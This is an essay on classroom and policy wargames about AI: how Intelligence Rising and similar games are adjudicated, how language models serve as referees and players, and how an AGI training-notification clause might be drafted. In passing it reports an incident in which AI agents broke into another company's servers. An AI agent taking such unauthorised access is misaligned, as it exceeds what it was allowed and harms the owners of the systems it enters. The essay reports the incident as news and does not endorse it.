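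It is difficult to check whether a country is portrayed accurately without someone from that country. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, describes a wargame on Arctic defence in which an AI system played Russia. NATO defence attachés who had taken part, and Russia specialists who had not, judged whether its behaviour was plausible, including how it escalated and whether it fitted Russian strategic culture. NSI acknowledges that their judgement was a substitute for actual Russian adversaries. An AI that behaved as Western specialists expect Russia to behave could be rated highly even if the specialists were wrong. Still, asking outside specialists is better than asking only the players, and a university could invite a China scholar to watch a session and comment on the Chinese delegation.

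Preparing players better would also help. Avin and colleagues gave players sheets describing their character and organisation, and in some early games the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to develop the role. A lecturer with 80 students would need 20 to 40 hours for those meetings, so most classes will have to rely on the sheets.

### Who is missing

Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on powerful actors and left out marginalised points of view. Leaving out a party often removes the issues that only that party would raise, and the players may never notice.

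A wargame run by Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, shows how much a different cast can add. The organisers first played the AI Futures exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then rewrote the scenario and roles. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played the new version in Warsaw. It added livestock companies, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates and their funders to the governments, AI companies and media. The scenario opens in January 2029, with China introducing AI-managed chicken farming at home and in parts of Africa.

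The US government banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round of the simulation. Animal advocates organised a strike by vegan employees at a major AI company over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly, but once the company had AGI it could replace the strikers, and the government ordered the company to fire them. Welfare groups and livestock companies began to agree on what AI-run farms should measure, but progress slowed because no law or retailer required it. Some advocacy groups lost their tax-exempt status after livestock lobbyists pressured the government.

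Players representing only presidents and AI companies would have had little reason to raise any of this. The strike matters beyond animal welfare because it suggests that employees who want to influence an AI company may need to act before the company can do without them. Real employees might not lose their influence so suddenly, since that loss depended on the game's assumption about what AGI could do.

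Even with the new roles, the United States and China moved towards war in every run, and in Warsaw an agreement to pause AI development soon collapsed. Participants found this striking, but it is weak evidence about the world, because the organisers had adapted their game from an exercise about a race between those two countries. Players spent so much effort on the race that the organisers would now require them to devote more of their actions to animals. The organisers also warn that the game was limited by how well players understood their characters. They had assigned roles by expertise, but the players came from the animal movement, so animal advocates were also playing the livestock companies.

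### How fast AI improves

Most assumptions in a role brief stay usable for years, but assumptions about the pace of AI can be out of date by the next term. The assumed pace can also turn out to be too fast or too slow.

In Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and the game's pace turned out to be closer to reality than their own estimates. They chose a fast timeline because they wanted drama, because role-play is good for exploring large changes, and because decision makers most need to prepare if change comes soon. None of these reasons is evidence that AI would improve quickly, so the designers were partly lucky. They also told players in every debrief that the timeline was biased, which is good practice.

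By contrast, the AI Futures exercise now assumes slower progress. Its Montréal version begins in January 2028 with an AI system that only matches a remote employee, whereas *AI 2027* had forecast superhuman AI by then.

A scenario written in early 2024 would now need substantial correction. At the time, an executive order by President Biden required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a US player who relied on those reports would be using information that companies no longer have to provide under it. A brief that put Chinese companies years behind would have looked doubtful by the same month, when China's DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that rivalled a leading American one on several tests. An inject announcing AI agents that write and run software on their own would no longer surprise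 players, since companies were selling such agents widely by 2025.

The most important correction for a treaty exercise is that AI capabilities also depend on the computation used after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gives better answers when it spends more computation on a question. Delegates working from the older scenario might limit only training compute and think they had limited what AI can do.

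The cast of a simulation can also become outdated. Avin and colleagues chose Tencent and Alphabet in 2020, whereas Contrary Research tells the player of the leading lab to think of OpenAI. The rivalry between the United States and China, however, would need little rewriting.

An organiser can put a date on each assumption and run the same briefs with two different timelines. Suppose AGI in the sample brief is five years away instead of nine months. China has time to catch up, so the designer changes the expected split without an agreement from 90–10 to 60–40. If both sides still put the risk at 5%, they need 57 and 38 points. That total of 95 exceeds the 90 available, so there is still no deal. But if China's scientists put the risk at 30%, China will settle for 28 points, and the total of 85 fits. With AGI nine months away, China could not get an agreement on any terms, even with the same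 30% estimate.

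## How the moves are judged

In the sample brief, scientists put the chance of losing control of AGI at 5%. If the United States rejects the joint project and finishes the system alone, the facilitator has to decide whether people lose control of it. One facilitator might roll a 20-sided die and announce a catastrophe on a 1, while another might rule that a company in such a hurry was bound to lose control. Two classes could therefore learn opposite lessons from the same brief.

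### Four ways to reach a ruling

Suppose the team playing the US government announces that it is nationalising the country's leading AI company.

Under free adjudication, the facilitator uses their own knowledge to decide what happens. They might say that Congress objects and the company's best researchers move abroad. This takes a minute and works for moves the designers didn't anticipate, but the answer depends on what the facilitator believes about American politics. The early Cambridge games worked this way. Avin and colleagues knew that the results depended on the facilitator's understanding of the world, and they tried to improve it by keeping up with research on AI and AI strategy.

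In a matrix game, players argue about a move's outcome by listing reasons why it would or would not achieve its goal (Hogan and Brennen, 2024, *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*). The US team might say that the president has emergency powers, and the company might reply that it would sue. The facilitator then rules on the arguments or turns them into odds for a die roll. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, describes a variant used by the wargamer Tom Mouat, in which everyone estimates the odds independently, all reveal their estimates at once, and the median becomes the odds. If five people write 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 90%, the median is 40%, whereas the average would be 46%, so one enthusiast can't shift the result much. Having to give reasons is useful in a classroom, but a team that would lose from a successful move has an incentive to estimate low.

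Fixed rules set in advance what a move requires and how likely it is to succeed. Nationalisation might use up four points of political influence and succeed if a six-sided die shows 4 or more. The ruling takes seconds, and a different facilitator would reach the same one. However, somebody has to choose those numbers, and no rulebook covers every move. In the 1820s, umpires of Kriegsspiel, the Prussian officers' wargame, used tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgement instead because the rules were too slow. Rules can still get in the way of teaching. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes games there in which learning the rules displaced learning the subject.

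A computer model calculates the outcome, as the climate model in World Climate does. It gives the same answer every time and can handle more variables than a person. A model could estimate how many chips the US government would control after taking over the company, but nobody has a tested equation to predict whether the researchers would resign.

Many games mix these methods. The US Naval War College calls a game "semi-rigid" when the rules produce a result that the lead adjudicator can change. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Georgia Tech, distinguishes between how much freedom the players have and how much the adjudicator has. In the board game Diplomacy, players can say anything to one another, but fixed rules settle every move. The survey classes Model UN as a game that gives both players and adjudicators wide freedom, although its staff usually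 have little to adjudicate.

Even a facilitator who follows rules has a lot of power over the game. Epstein draws on the wargaming work of Stephen Downes-Martin, who considers the adjudicator the dominant player because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the world everyone else has to respond to. Downes-Martin recommends analysing adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as players'.

### One turn of Intelligence Rising

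Intelligence Rising uses both judgement and rules. It grew out of a three-player role-play that Avin joined at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. The designers wrote the first complete set of rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019, and began testing an online version of the game in April 2020. CSER says the rules made sessions more consistent and allowed people with less expertise to run them.

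Usually two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each team has a budget, soft power (roughly, political influence), hard power (military) and cyber power. A technology tree shows which discoveries a team needs before it can attempt others. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments.

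The top level of the tree has two systems, AGI and a comprehensive set of AI services. The game defines AGI as an AI that acts as an agent to pursue goals. The designers call both systems "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to two policy actions and decides how to use its AI talent, a stock of research capacity. They can keep either kind of decision secret. No team sees what the others have committed to until the facilitator resolves everything at once, so a team may have broken a promise it made during negotiation before the others find out.

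The turn below follows this structure, with invented moves and numbers.

| Team | First policy action | Second policy action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Restrict chip exports to China (3 soft power) | Offer visas to AI researchers (1 budget) | 1 talent on safety, public |
| China | Steal Alphabet's research (3 cyber power), secret | Subsidise chip factories (2 budget) | 1 talent on safety, public |
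| Alphabet | Hire researchers from rivals (2 budget) | Lobby against regulation (1 soft power) | 4 talent on the next level of the language lane, secret |
| Tencent | Fund university scholarships (1 budget) | Advertise abroad (1 soft power) | 3 talent on software that replaces office workers, public |

In the 2020 tabletop version, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts into a project. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one six-sided die shows a 5 or 6. Alphabet, with four dice, fails only if all of them miss, which happens 16 times in 81, so it has an 80% chance of success. Tencent, with three dice, has a 70% chance. If Alphabet split its talent evenly between two projects, it would have a 56% chance on each and a 31% chance of completing both.

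The theft could be decided by having China and Alphabet each roll a die and add their cyber power, with China needing the higher total. China is using 3 points and Alphabet has 2, so China succeeds in 21 of the 36 possible rolls, or 58%. If the United States had lent Alphabet two points of its cyber power, China's chance would have fallen to 28%. But the United States had only two actions, and it used them on chips and visas. The designers set this limit to make teams decide what deserved their attention.

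Suppose all three attempts succeed. The facilitator privately tells Alphabet that it has reached the next level and China what it has stolen. The US team learns about neither. Everyone learns that Tencent's software has put office workers out of a job. In the game, this is a "concern", a harmful effect of AI that teams can spend actions on reducing. No team has done so, so global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to 6. The dispute over chips lowers it to 5. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe stability falling to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed concerns and hostile moves between the United States and China.

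In this turn, the facilitator still has to decide how much influence an export ban requires, whether other chip-making countries would join it, and how angry the office workers are, because the rules don't cover these. Facilitators of the real game differed in how they handled some important questions, including nationalisation and how safe an advanced AI system was.

### What the facilitators reported

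The main evidence on how people play Intelligence Rising is a study by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, released in 2024 and published in *Futures* in 2025. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox ran the games, sometimes together. All three also helped design the game and write the study.

The facilitator was supposed to fill in a form after each game, recording the main events and how far each of 11 themes had come up, but this was done for 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who had not run any games, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of their own forms. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines, strategies and behaviour. Saeri led a session in which they grouped their answers and discussed what the groups had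 in common.

This is a sensible way to organise what three experienced facilitators remember, but it isn't a count of what happened. Most of the games had no form to check their memories against, so "most games" in the study means most games as the facilitators recall them.

The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are already worried about AI.

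The facilitators found 12 groups of recurring patterns. Teams raced one another, spied on one another, hacked rivals' research, and built up talent and computing power. Several teams often reached transformative AI together on the last turn. Teams split into American and Chinese blocs, and those behind sometimes attacked the leader. Taiwan came up often but did not decide the game, and disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI but did not stop it. Governments reacted late, American elections upset long-term plans, and US officials argued with companies over autonomous weapons. Cooperation was difficult and usually needed government intervention.

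### What the rules produced and what players chose

One objection is that the designers wrote many of these patterns into the game. The finding that races are destabilising is a good test case, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the game mechanics connected with each pattern. They connect this one with the victory conditions and the three kinds of power.

The victory conditions give a team that is behind a reason to attack. Each team has its own way to win and may lose its chance if a rival deploys transformative AI first. Because there are three kinds of power, a team with poor research can still have plenty of cyber or hard power to attack with. The game is also about to end, so teams gain little by saving power for later, whereas a real government would have to live with the consequences of an attack.

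The scoring alone can determine whether an attack makes sense. Suppose a player gets 100 points for winning and nothing otherwise, and China is so far behind that it will lose if it waits. If an attack has a 30% chance of stopping the leader, and China would then have a 40% chance of winning, attacking is worth 12 points on average, while waiting is worth 0. China should attack even if this makes a disaster more likely, because a disaster also scores 0.

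Now suppose China also gets 50 points if another country deploys safe AI and China keeps its independence. If this has a 70% chance of happening when China waits, waiting is worth 35 points. Attacking is still worth 12 if China would lose its independence after a failed attack, so this one rule change makes waiting a better move than attacking.

A player in one online game noticed this problem. He complained that the game could only end with one party winning or everyone losing, and wanted a version that all the parties could win together. He had cooperated early on because he liked the idea, but nothing in the game rewarded him for it. In the same game, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters to stop the company from building AGI. The rules made an attack attractive, but a remark by the facilitator helped decide the kind of attack. The player for China said afterwards that he had thought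 only of anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator told him privately that other countries would condone military force.

Still, the rules did not force anyone to attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report attacks by the trailing side in "quite a few" games. In others, players negotiated after a sudden shift in who was ahead, or did not respond. The same distinction between what the rules forced and what players chose applies to other patterns in the study.

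| Pattern | What the designers or facilitator decided | What the players decided |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fall behind companies | Companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early | Some government players worked on misinformation while companies pursued transformative AI |
| Elections disrupt US policy | An election every second turn, settled by dice | How the new president behaved |
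| Nationalisation is harder in the US than in China | Extra checks for opposition from Congress or the company's lawyers | Whether to attempt it |
| The Chinese government and company act as one | Each government had a company from its own country in the game | Players planned together without being told to |
| No team delays a finished system over safety | The facilitator offered a delay in almost every game | Every team that could deploy did so |

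The last row is the most interesting evidence about players. The victory conditions and the fear of a rival pushed them towards deployment, but they had an explicit alternative, and many of them were already concerned about safety. The online game just described may have been an exception. According to the facilitator's summary, China spent years checking its system before deploying it fully. It had a decisive lead in cyber power by then, so it risked little by waiting. This fits the idea that players rush when a rival is close. It also shows why a claim about every game has to be checked against complete records.

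One of the study's strongest conclusions comes almost entirely from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that in virtually all games, humanity's survival came down to a roll of the dice, and that everyone should find this unacceptable. But they wrote the rule that requires the roll, and it usually applies even if every party has kept to an agreement to slow down until the AI is safe. The rule reflects their reasonable belief, held before anyone played, that nobody can be certain such a system is safe.

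The facilitators say that running the game has made them much more worried about a military conflict over AI. But the 43 groups they watched were responding to incentives the facilitators had designed, and the facilitators decided the results of many of the moves. They may therefore have been learning partly from their own choices, and the conflicts in the game are a weaker reason to worry than if the groups had invented them unprompted.

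The findings may still be true. If AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a government that is behind has the same motive outside the game as in it. But the evidence for the finding is then whatever supports the assumption about AGI, and another 43 games under the same rules would add very little. Games can show what follows from an assumption, including consequences its author missed. To find out how much the findings depend on the scoring, an organiser would need to run similar groups under different victory conditions. The 43 games can't provide that comparison because their core rules hardly changed.

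Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about most of these weaknesses. They acknowledge that facilitators who also designed the game steer its stories, whether they mean to or not. They recruited new facilitators through their own networks. The three facilitators compared notes between games, so their recollections aren't independent, and they ran sessions differently, which makes their experiences harder to compare. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people in Europe and North America. The designers also focused on large companies and underestimated the role start-ups would play. They would like other teams to build their own games and compare the results.

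### Hurried rulings and open rules

Readers can trace the rules behind these findings only because the designers wrote them down and published an account of them. A facilitator who makes free judgements also has assumptions about who would attack whom, but players may never find out what they are. This is the best argument for fixed rules in a classroom, even crude ones. Students who think an election every four years distorts the game can say so, and the lecturer can change the rule and run the game again.

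Rules help less if the players can't see them. When the Intelligence Rising team invited comments on a version of the game, many of the rules were still known only to the developers. One reader replied that he could offer almost no useful feedback without knowing them.

Players notice when a ruling is rushed. One person who had taken part in an AI Futures exercise and a shorter game of the same kind wished he could trust either to respond accurately to creative strategies. He felt that both depended on how quickly the game master could improvise. In the online game described above, the facilitator admitted he should have rolled dice to see whether Alphabet could hide its research from the US government, but he didn't because the move caught him off guard.

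The workload makes such mistakes likely. Four teams with two policy actions each produce eight actions a turn. A facilitator who allows 15 minutes to resolve them has less than two minutes for each, and also has to deal with the research and describe how the world has changed. According to the German armed forces' wargaming handbook, which Epstein cites, rulings should be quick, consistent and clearly explained to the players, but it is difficult to achieve all three in two minutes.

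A lecturer could reduce the pressure by taking a break between turns, having a second person handle the research dice, or fixing the odds of common moves in advance. Writing one sentence of reasoning for each ruling would take a little longer but would give students something specific to challenge in the debrief. Wargamers use the term "hand wave" for an event that breaks a game's own rules because the umpires lost track of their assumptions, and they recommend recording the main assumptions behind each ruling.

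### Language models as referees

A language model can produce a ruling in seconds, which makes it an attractive substitute for an overworked facilitator. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in a simple tabletop exercise.

An early system of this kind was Snow Globe, which Hogan and Brennen built at the research arm of In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation that works with US intelligence agencies. One model acts as the facilitator and others can act as players. Each player states a plan, and the facilitator is told to combine them into a story of what happens next. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to this instruction was enough to produce events that nobody had planned. The model sometimes repeated itself or made up plans that the players had never proposed. They recommended a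 small model that could run on a laptop, so the best models today may not share these faults.

Epstein tested more recent ones, using 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players followed a script. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only how the referee set the target, so any difference in the result came from the referee.

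Under the fixed rules, a player states the chance that an action will work and lists arguments for and against it. If the player claims 60%, a 20-sided die must land on 9 or higher, which happens 60% of the time. If the arguments for outnumber those against, the roll gains the difference, up to a maximum of 3. Two more arguments for than against therefore raise the real chance to 70%. In one such case, the die showed 10, so the total was 12 and the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was free to choose its own target, set it at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same 10 failed.

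Epstein then had the models judge the same actions again. When they could set the target freely, Gemini reversed 13.5% of its own results and Anthropic's Opus 5 reversed 15.9%. When they could only adjust the rulebook's number, the figures fell to 6.1% and 2.9%. Switching models changed only about 3 percentage points more results than having the same model judge again, and that difference is uncertain with nine games. How the target is set therefore matters at least as much as the choice of model.

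If the same rates held in a five-turn game of Intelligence Rising with 40 policy actions, a model judging freely would reverse about six results on a second reading, while a model that started from fixed rules would reverse one or two. A single reversal could change the story, for example if it decided whether a theft of research succeeded.

A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results. Because the changes went in both directions, the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so the success rate alone would not reveal how many results had changed. The changes could still affect what a game appears to show. One of the original exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time a model judged the actions again.

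Consistent rulings can still be inaccurate. The fixed rules are always consistent, but they favour players who claim high odds or think up more arguments. The scripted players claimed an average chance of 58.5%, and the rules gave them 74.3%. Epstein doesn't claim to know which rulings were right. He also runs the organisation that produced the exercise, and his study has not been peer reviewed. He tested no human referees, and a tired facilitator might be less consistent than either model.

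### Language models as players

Computers played wargames long before language models existed. In the 1980s, RAND built a strategy simulation that could include both human and computer players. When the US military replaced people with computer models in early games, play became more "rational" but also involved more use of nuclear weapons.

Language models made free-form moves practical, and researchers soon compared the models' choices with those of human experts. Epstein cites two such studies of crisis games from 2024, one by Rivera and colleagues and one by Lamparth and colleagues. According to Matlin and colleagues, the Lamparth study found brittle reasoning, invented facts and failure to follow the rules. Both studies used models that are now more than two years old, so these faults are a poor guide to what current models would do.

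Hogan and Brennen also tested whether a model would play a character. They ran a crisis between two fictional countries 20 times for each of three combinations of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when one was a hawk, and 14 times when both were hawks. They take this as evidence that personality affected the outcome. But the hawks had instructions to pursue their goals even if this meant starting a war, while the doves had instructions to avoid war at all costs. Much of the result therefore followed from the instructions, as it did in Intelligence Rising.

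The CIA has since used Snow Globe with human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis. Each had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a personality such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Strategist. The people still made the decisions, because the organisers wanted to see how intelligence officers might work with AI.

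Participants gave the game an average of 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested something they had not considered. Three-quarters of six participants is not a whole number, so presumably only four answered. All the respondents thought their assistant "seemed accurate", but this measures their confidence in it, and the report includes no independent check of its accuracy. A more useful result came from earlier testing, in which a small model kept favouring diplomacy even when its assigned character would not have. A class that used such a model to play China might conclude that China was easy to negotiate with.

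More capable models may play a role more convincingly, and the Arctic wargame in which an AI played Russia was an attempt to show this. After reviewing 100 studies, Matlin and colleagues argue that AI is rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. They also call for more research on safety and on how models reach their decisions.

There is a good case for using models to play many more games than people could. As writers in War on the Rocks point out, human players differ in background and mood, and games encourage them to act more than real leaders do. Controlling for these factors would take more games than even a well-funded organisation could run with people. With models, an organiser could run a scenario hundreds of times, changing one rule at a time, a comparison that the study of Intelligence Rising lacks.

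Results from games played by language models are hard to interpret. A War on the Rocks commentary on Payne's study of models in nuclear crises argues that such games provide data on language models, not on the human behaviour behind real conflicts. If a model playing China attacks in a hundred runs when it falls behind, the organiser has learned how one model responds to one brief. The runs are still useful for testing the game, because the organiser can find a scoring rule that makes war almost inevitable and fix it before 30 students arrive to play.

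## Drafting an agreement on AGI

In a Model UN-style committee, a delegation could take the sentence "No training run above 10^26 FLOP without notification" from a position paper to a final vote in an afternoon. Turning it into law that binds governments would probably take years, and much of that work would come after the stage at which the simulation ends.

### From position paper to roll call

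Each delegation starts with a position paper explaining what its country wants and why. India's might accept notification but oppose any limit on how many chips India can buy. After short opening speeches, the chair suspends formal debate, and delegates move around the room looking for allies. A group that agrees on the main points writes a working paper, an unofficial draft it can still change freely. If enough delegations support the paper, it becomes a draft resolution and the committee moves on to amendments. Conference rules vary, but an amendment that every sponsor accepts usually goes straight into the text, and the committee votes on the others. It then votes on the whole draft, often by simple majority.

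Amy Janzwood, a political scientist at McGill University, describes how she adapted this procedure for a class of 150 students in *Negotiating the future*, published by McGill Teaching and Academic Programs. Her students drafted a treaty on phasing out fossil fuels, not on AI. She assigned them at random to more than 35 delegations, which included states, fossil fuel companies, campaign groups and media. In the first of two 80-minute classes, the delegations gave opening statements and then sorted themselves into committees, each drafting one part of the treaty. In the second, they finished their drafts, amended the treaty clause by clause and held a roll-call vote.

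Even at one minute each, the opening statements would have taken over half an hour, leaving about two hours for drafting, amending and voting. Janzwood admits that the amendments were rushed, though she thinks the last hours of real treaty-making are equally frantic. In their written reflections, students discussed leadership, coalitions and the difficulty of balancing national interests. These are worthwhile lessons about bargaining, but two hours may be too short for students to learn how a badly worded definition can ruin a treaty.

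### From mandate to entry into force

Treaty negotiators work under instructions from their government, called a mandate, and need its permission to go beyond them. They put disputed words in square brackets and bargain until they can remove the brackets. They usually work by consensus, so one determined government can hold up the text. Signing the finished treaty normally shows only that a state intends to join. To be bound, the state has to ratify it, often after a vote in its legislature. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it.

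The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, has taken an AI treaty through most of these steps. According to the Council, one committee began studying in 2019 whether a treaty was feasible, and another took over in 2022 to draft it. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States and Japan but not China, also took part, as did 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry. Only states and the EU can sign the treaty.

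The Council's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* shows the text midway through negotiations. A bracketed phrase in the preamble condemned the use of AI "by some States for repressive purposes". The final preamble still opposes repressive uses but no longer mentions "some States", so it doesn't imply that particular governments are responsible for them.

Other changes weakened governments' obligations. The 2023 draft required each party to create mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. The text opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2024) only requires each party to assess whether it needs one. A bracketed clause in the draft mentioned a tribunal that would make binding decisions on disputes, but under the final clause the parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. Each party can also choose whether to apply the convention's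 principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second.

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Ten parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed it the day it opened for signature in Vilnius, 5 September 2024. The Dutch government's treaty register lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania, in June 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

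Ratification has been much slower, and the convention is still not in force seven years after work on it began. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the register shows no other ratification. The convention needs five, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU isn't a member. Even if four more signatories, including three members, had ratified in mid-October 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 February 2027, because it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

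The convention would do little about AGI even if it were in force. It excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that by signing, governments take on no obligation directed at general-purpose AI. A company training an AGI would probably fall outside the convention until it released the system or tested it in a way that could interfere with people's rights. A class can therefore learn a great deal about procedure from the convention, but would need another model for the clause on training runs.

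### One clause in full

The proposed clause has no subject, so it gives nobody a duty. It also leaves open what counts as a training run.

A company might use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, then another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it (train it further). Neither run exceeds the limit, but together they do, at 1.1 × 10^26. If the treaty counts each run separately, a company can avoid notification by splitting up its training. If it adds them together, a small firm could download a model that took 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, add 2 × 10^24 of its own, and cross the limit after doing only 2% of the work.

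Joint training runs raise a similar problem. An American company and a French one might each contribute 6 × 10^25 FLOP from their own data centres. Neither has exceeded the limit, but together they have used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train the model, so the limit has to apply to each model rather than each company. The drafters must then decide whether the United States, France or both should notify. A company might also rent chips in a third country, whose government may know more about the run than the company's own government does.

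Timing matters too. Governments can't respond to a run before it starts unless they hear about it in advance, but an advance notice has to rely on an estimate, and a run that a company planned at 8 × 10^25 FLOP may go on for longer than expected. Here is an invented redraft that tries to deal with these problems:

> 1. Each Party shall notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before a developer begins training that will bring a model's total above 10^26 FLOP. This duty applies to every Party where the developer has its headquarters or the chips are located.
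> 2. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both on the model and on any earlier model it was built from.
> 3. Training by a developer that contributes less than 10^25 FLOP to the total does not require notification.
> 4. If a run will exceed the estimate on which a Party relied, that Party shall notify the Secretariat before the total passes 10^26 FLOP.

Paragraph 3 protects the small firm but creates a new gap. Eleven companies could each contribute just under 10^25 FLOP and together pass the limit without any government having to give notice. A good exercise would be to ask half the students to evade this redraft and the other half to repair it. Even a perfect version would give no government the power to stop a run, since the clause requires only notification. Detecting a run that a government has kept secret is a separate problem.

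A FLOP count is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The limit also becomes outdated as training methods improve, because developers need fewer calculations to reach the same capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^26 ÷ 3^*t* after *t* years to cover models of the same capability. The table compares this with a sixfold yearly improvement, chosen to show how sensitive the result is to the rate.

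| Years after drafting | FLOP needed if efficiency triples yearly | Time on 16,000 chips | FLOP needed if efficiency rises sixfold yearly | Time on 16,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 73 days | 10^26 | 73 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 24 days | 1.7 × 10^25 | 12 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8 days | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3 days | 4.6 × 10^23 | 8 hours |

The times are based on a calculation by Scher and colleagues that 16 Nvidia H100 chips need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, and on the assumption that larger groups of chips are equally efficient. After two years of threefold annual improvement, a developer could match a model that once required notification with a ninth of the computation, and the clause would not apply.

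Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If a similar advance came just after an annual review, the limit would be badly out of date for most of the following year.

Suppose the Council of Europe's convention had included the 10^26 limit when it opened for signature in September 2024. At the threefold rate, the limit would have been nine times too high two years later, with the treaty still not in force. Correcting the limit would also be slow, because an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it. Drafters can avoid this by putting the number in an annex that a technical body may change, but then legislators have to approve a treaty without knowing what the limit will be in two years. A lower limit also affects more developers.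 By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

### What published drafts propose

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Their draft agreement has 15 articles and is much stricter than the classroom clause. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government concerned would have to report the run in advance, with its code and training data, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve it in writing. The classroom clause wouldn't require notice until a run was 10,000 times larger than the smallest run that would need approval under this draft.

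Some drafters set low limits on AI training because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. A delegate who thinks the risk is tiny would have little reason to accept those limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four ban training above a stated limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the other four concentrate on verification and leave the number open. Students can't look up the correct limit, because it depends on how dangerous they think AI is and how much they would give up to reduce the danger.

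The MIRI draft resolves some of the questions about the clause. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and each government reports for everyone within its jurisdiction. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. But neither the definitions nor the article on training specifies whether several runs on the same model count together. A company could propose ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each below the limit, and it would be up to the inspectors to object.

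To keep the limits current, the head of a technical body could change them immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. It could also amend the agreement, while other countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them. This would be much faster than getting every party's consent, but Brazil would be joining an agreement that two other governments could rewrite. A class could debate the same text twice, first with a veto for every delegation, as in the Glasgow game, and then under MIRI's rules, to see what Brazil asks for in return for joining without a vote.

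Leaving would also be difficult under the MIRI draft. It requires 12 months' notice, whereas a party to the Council of Europe's convention can leave a little over three months after giving notice. A departing country would have to disable its large groups of AI chips or move them abroad under the control of the draft's own council. Parties could use force as a last resort against any country trying to build superintelligence, including one that had never joined.

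Scher and colleagues admit that there isn't the political will for such an agreement and describe many of their numbers as best guesses. The draft's closing articles cover revision, withdrawal and duration, but not how many countries must ratify it before it enters into force. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law. The draft is therefore more useful to a class as a set of mechanisms to argue about than as a finished treaty.

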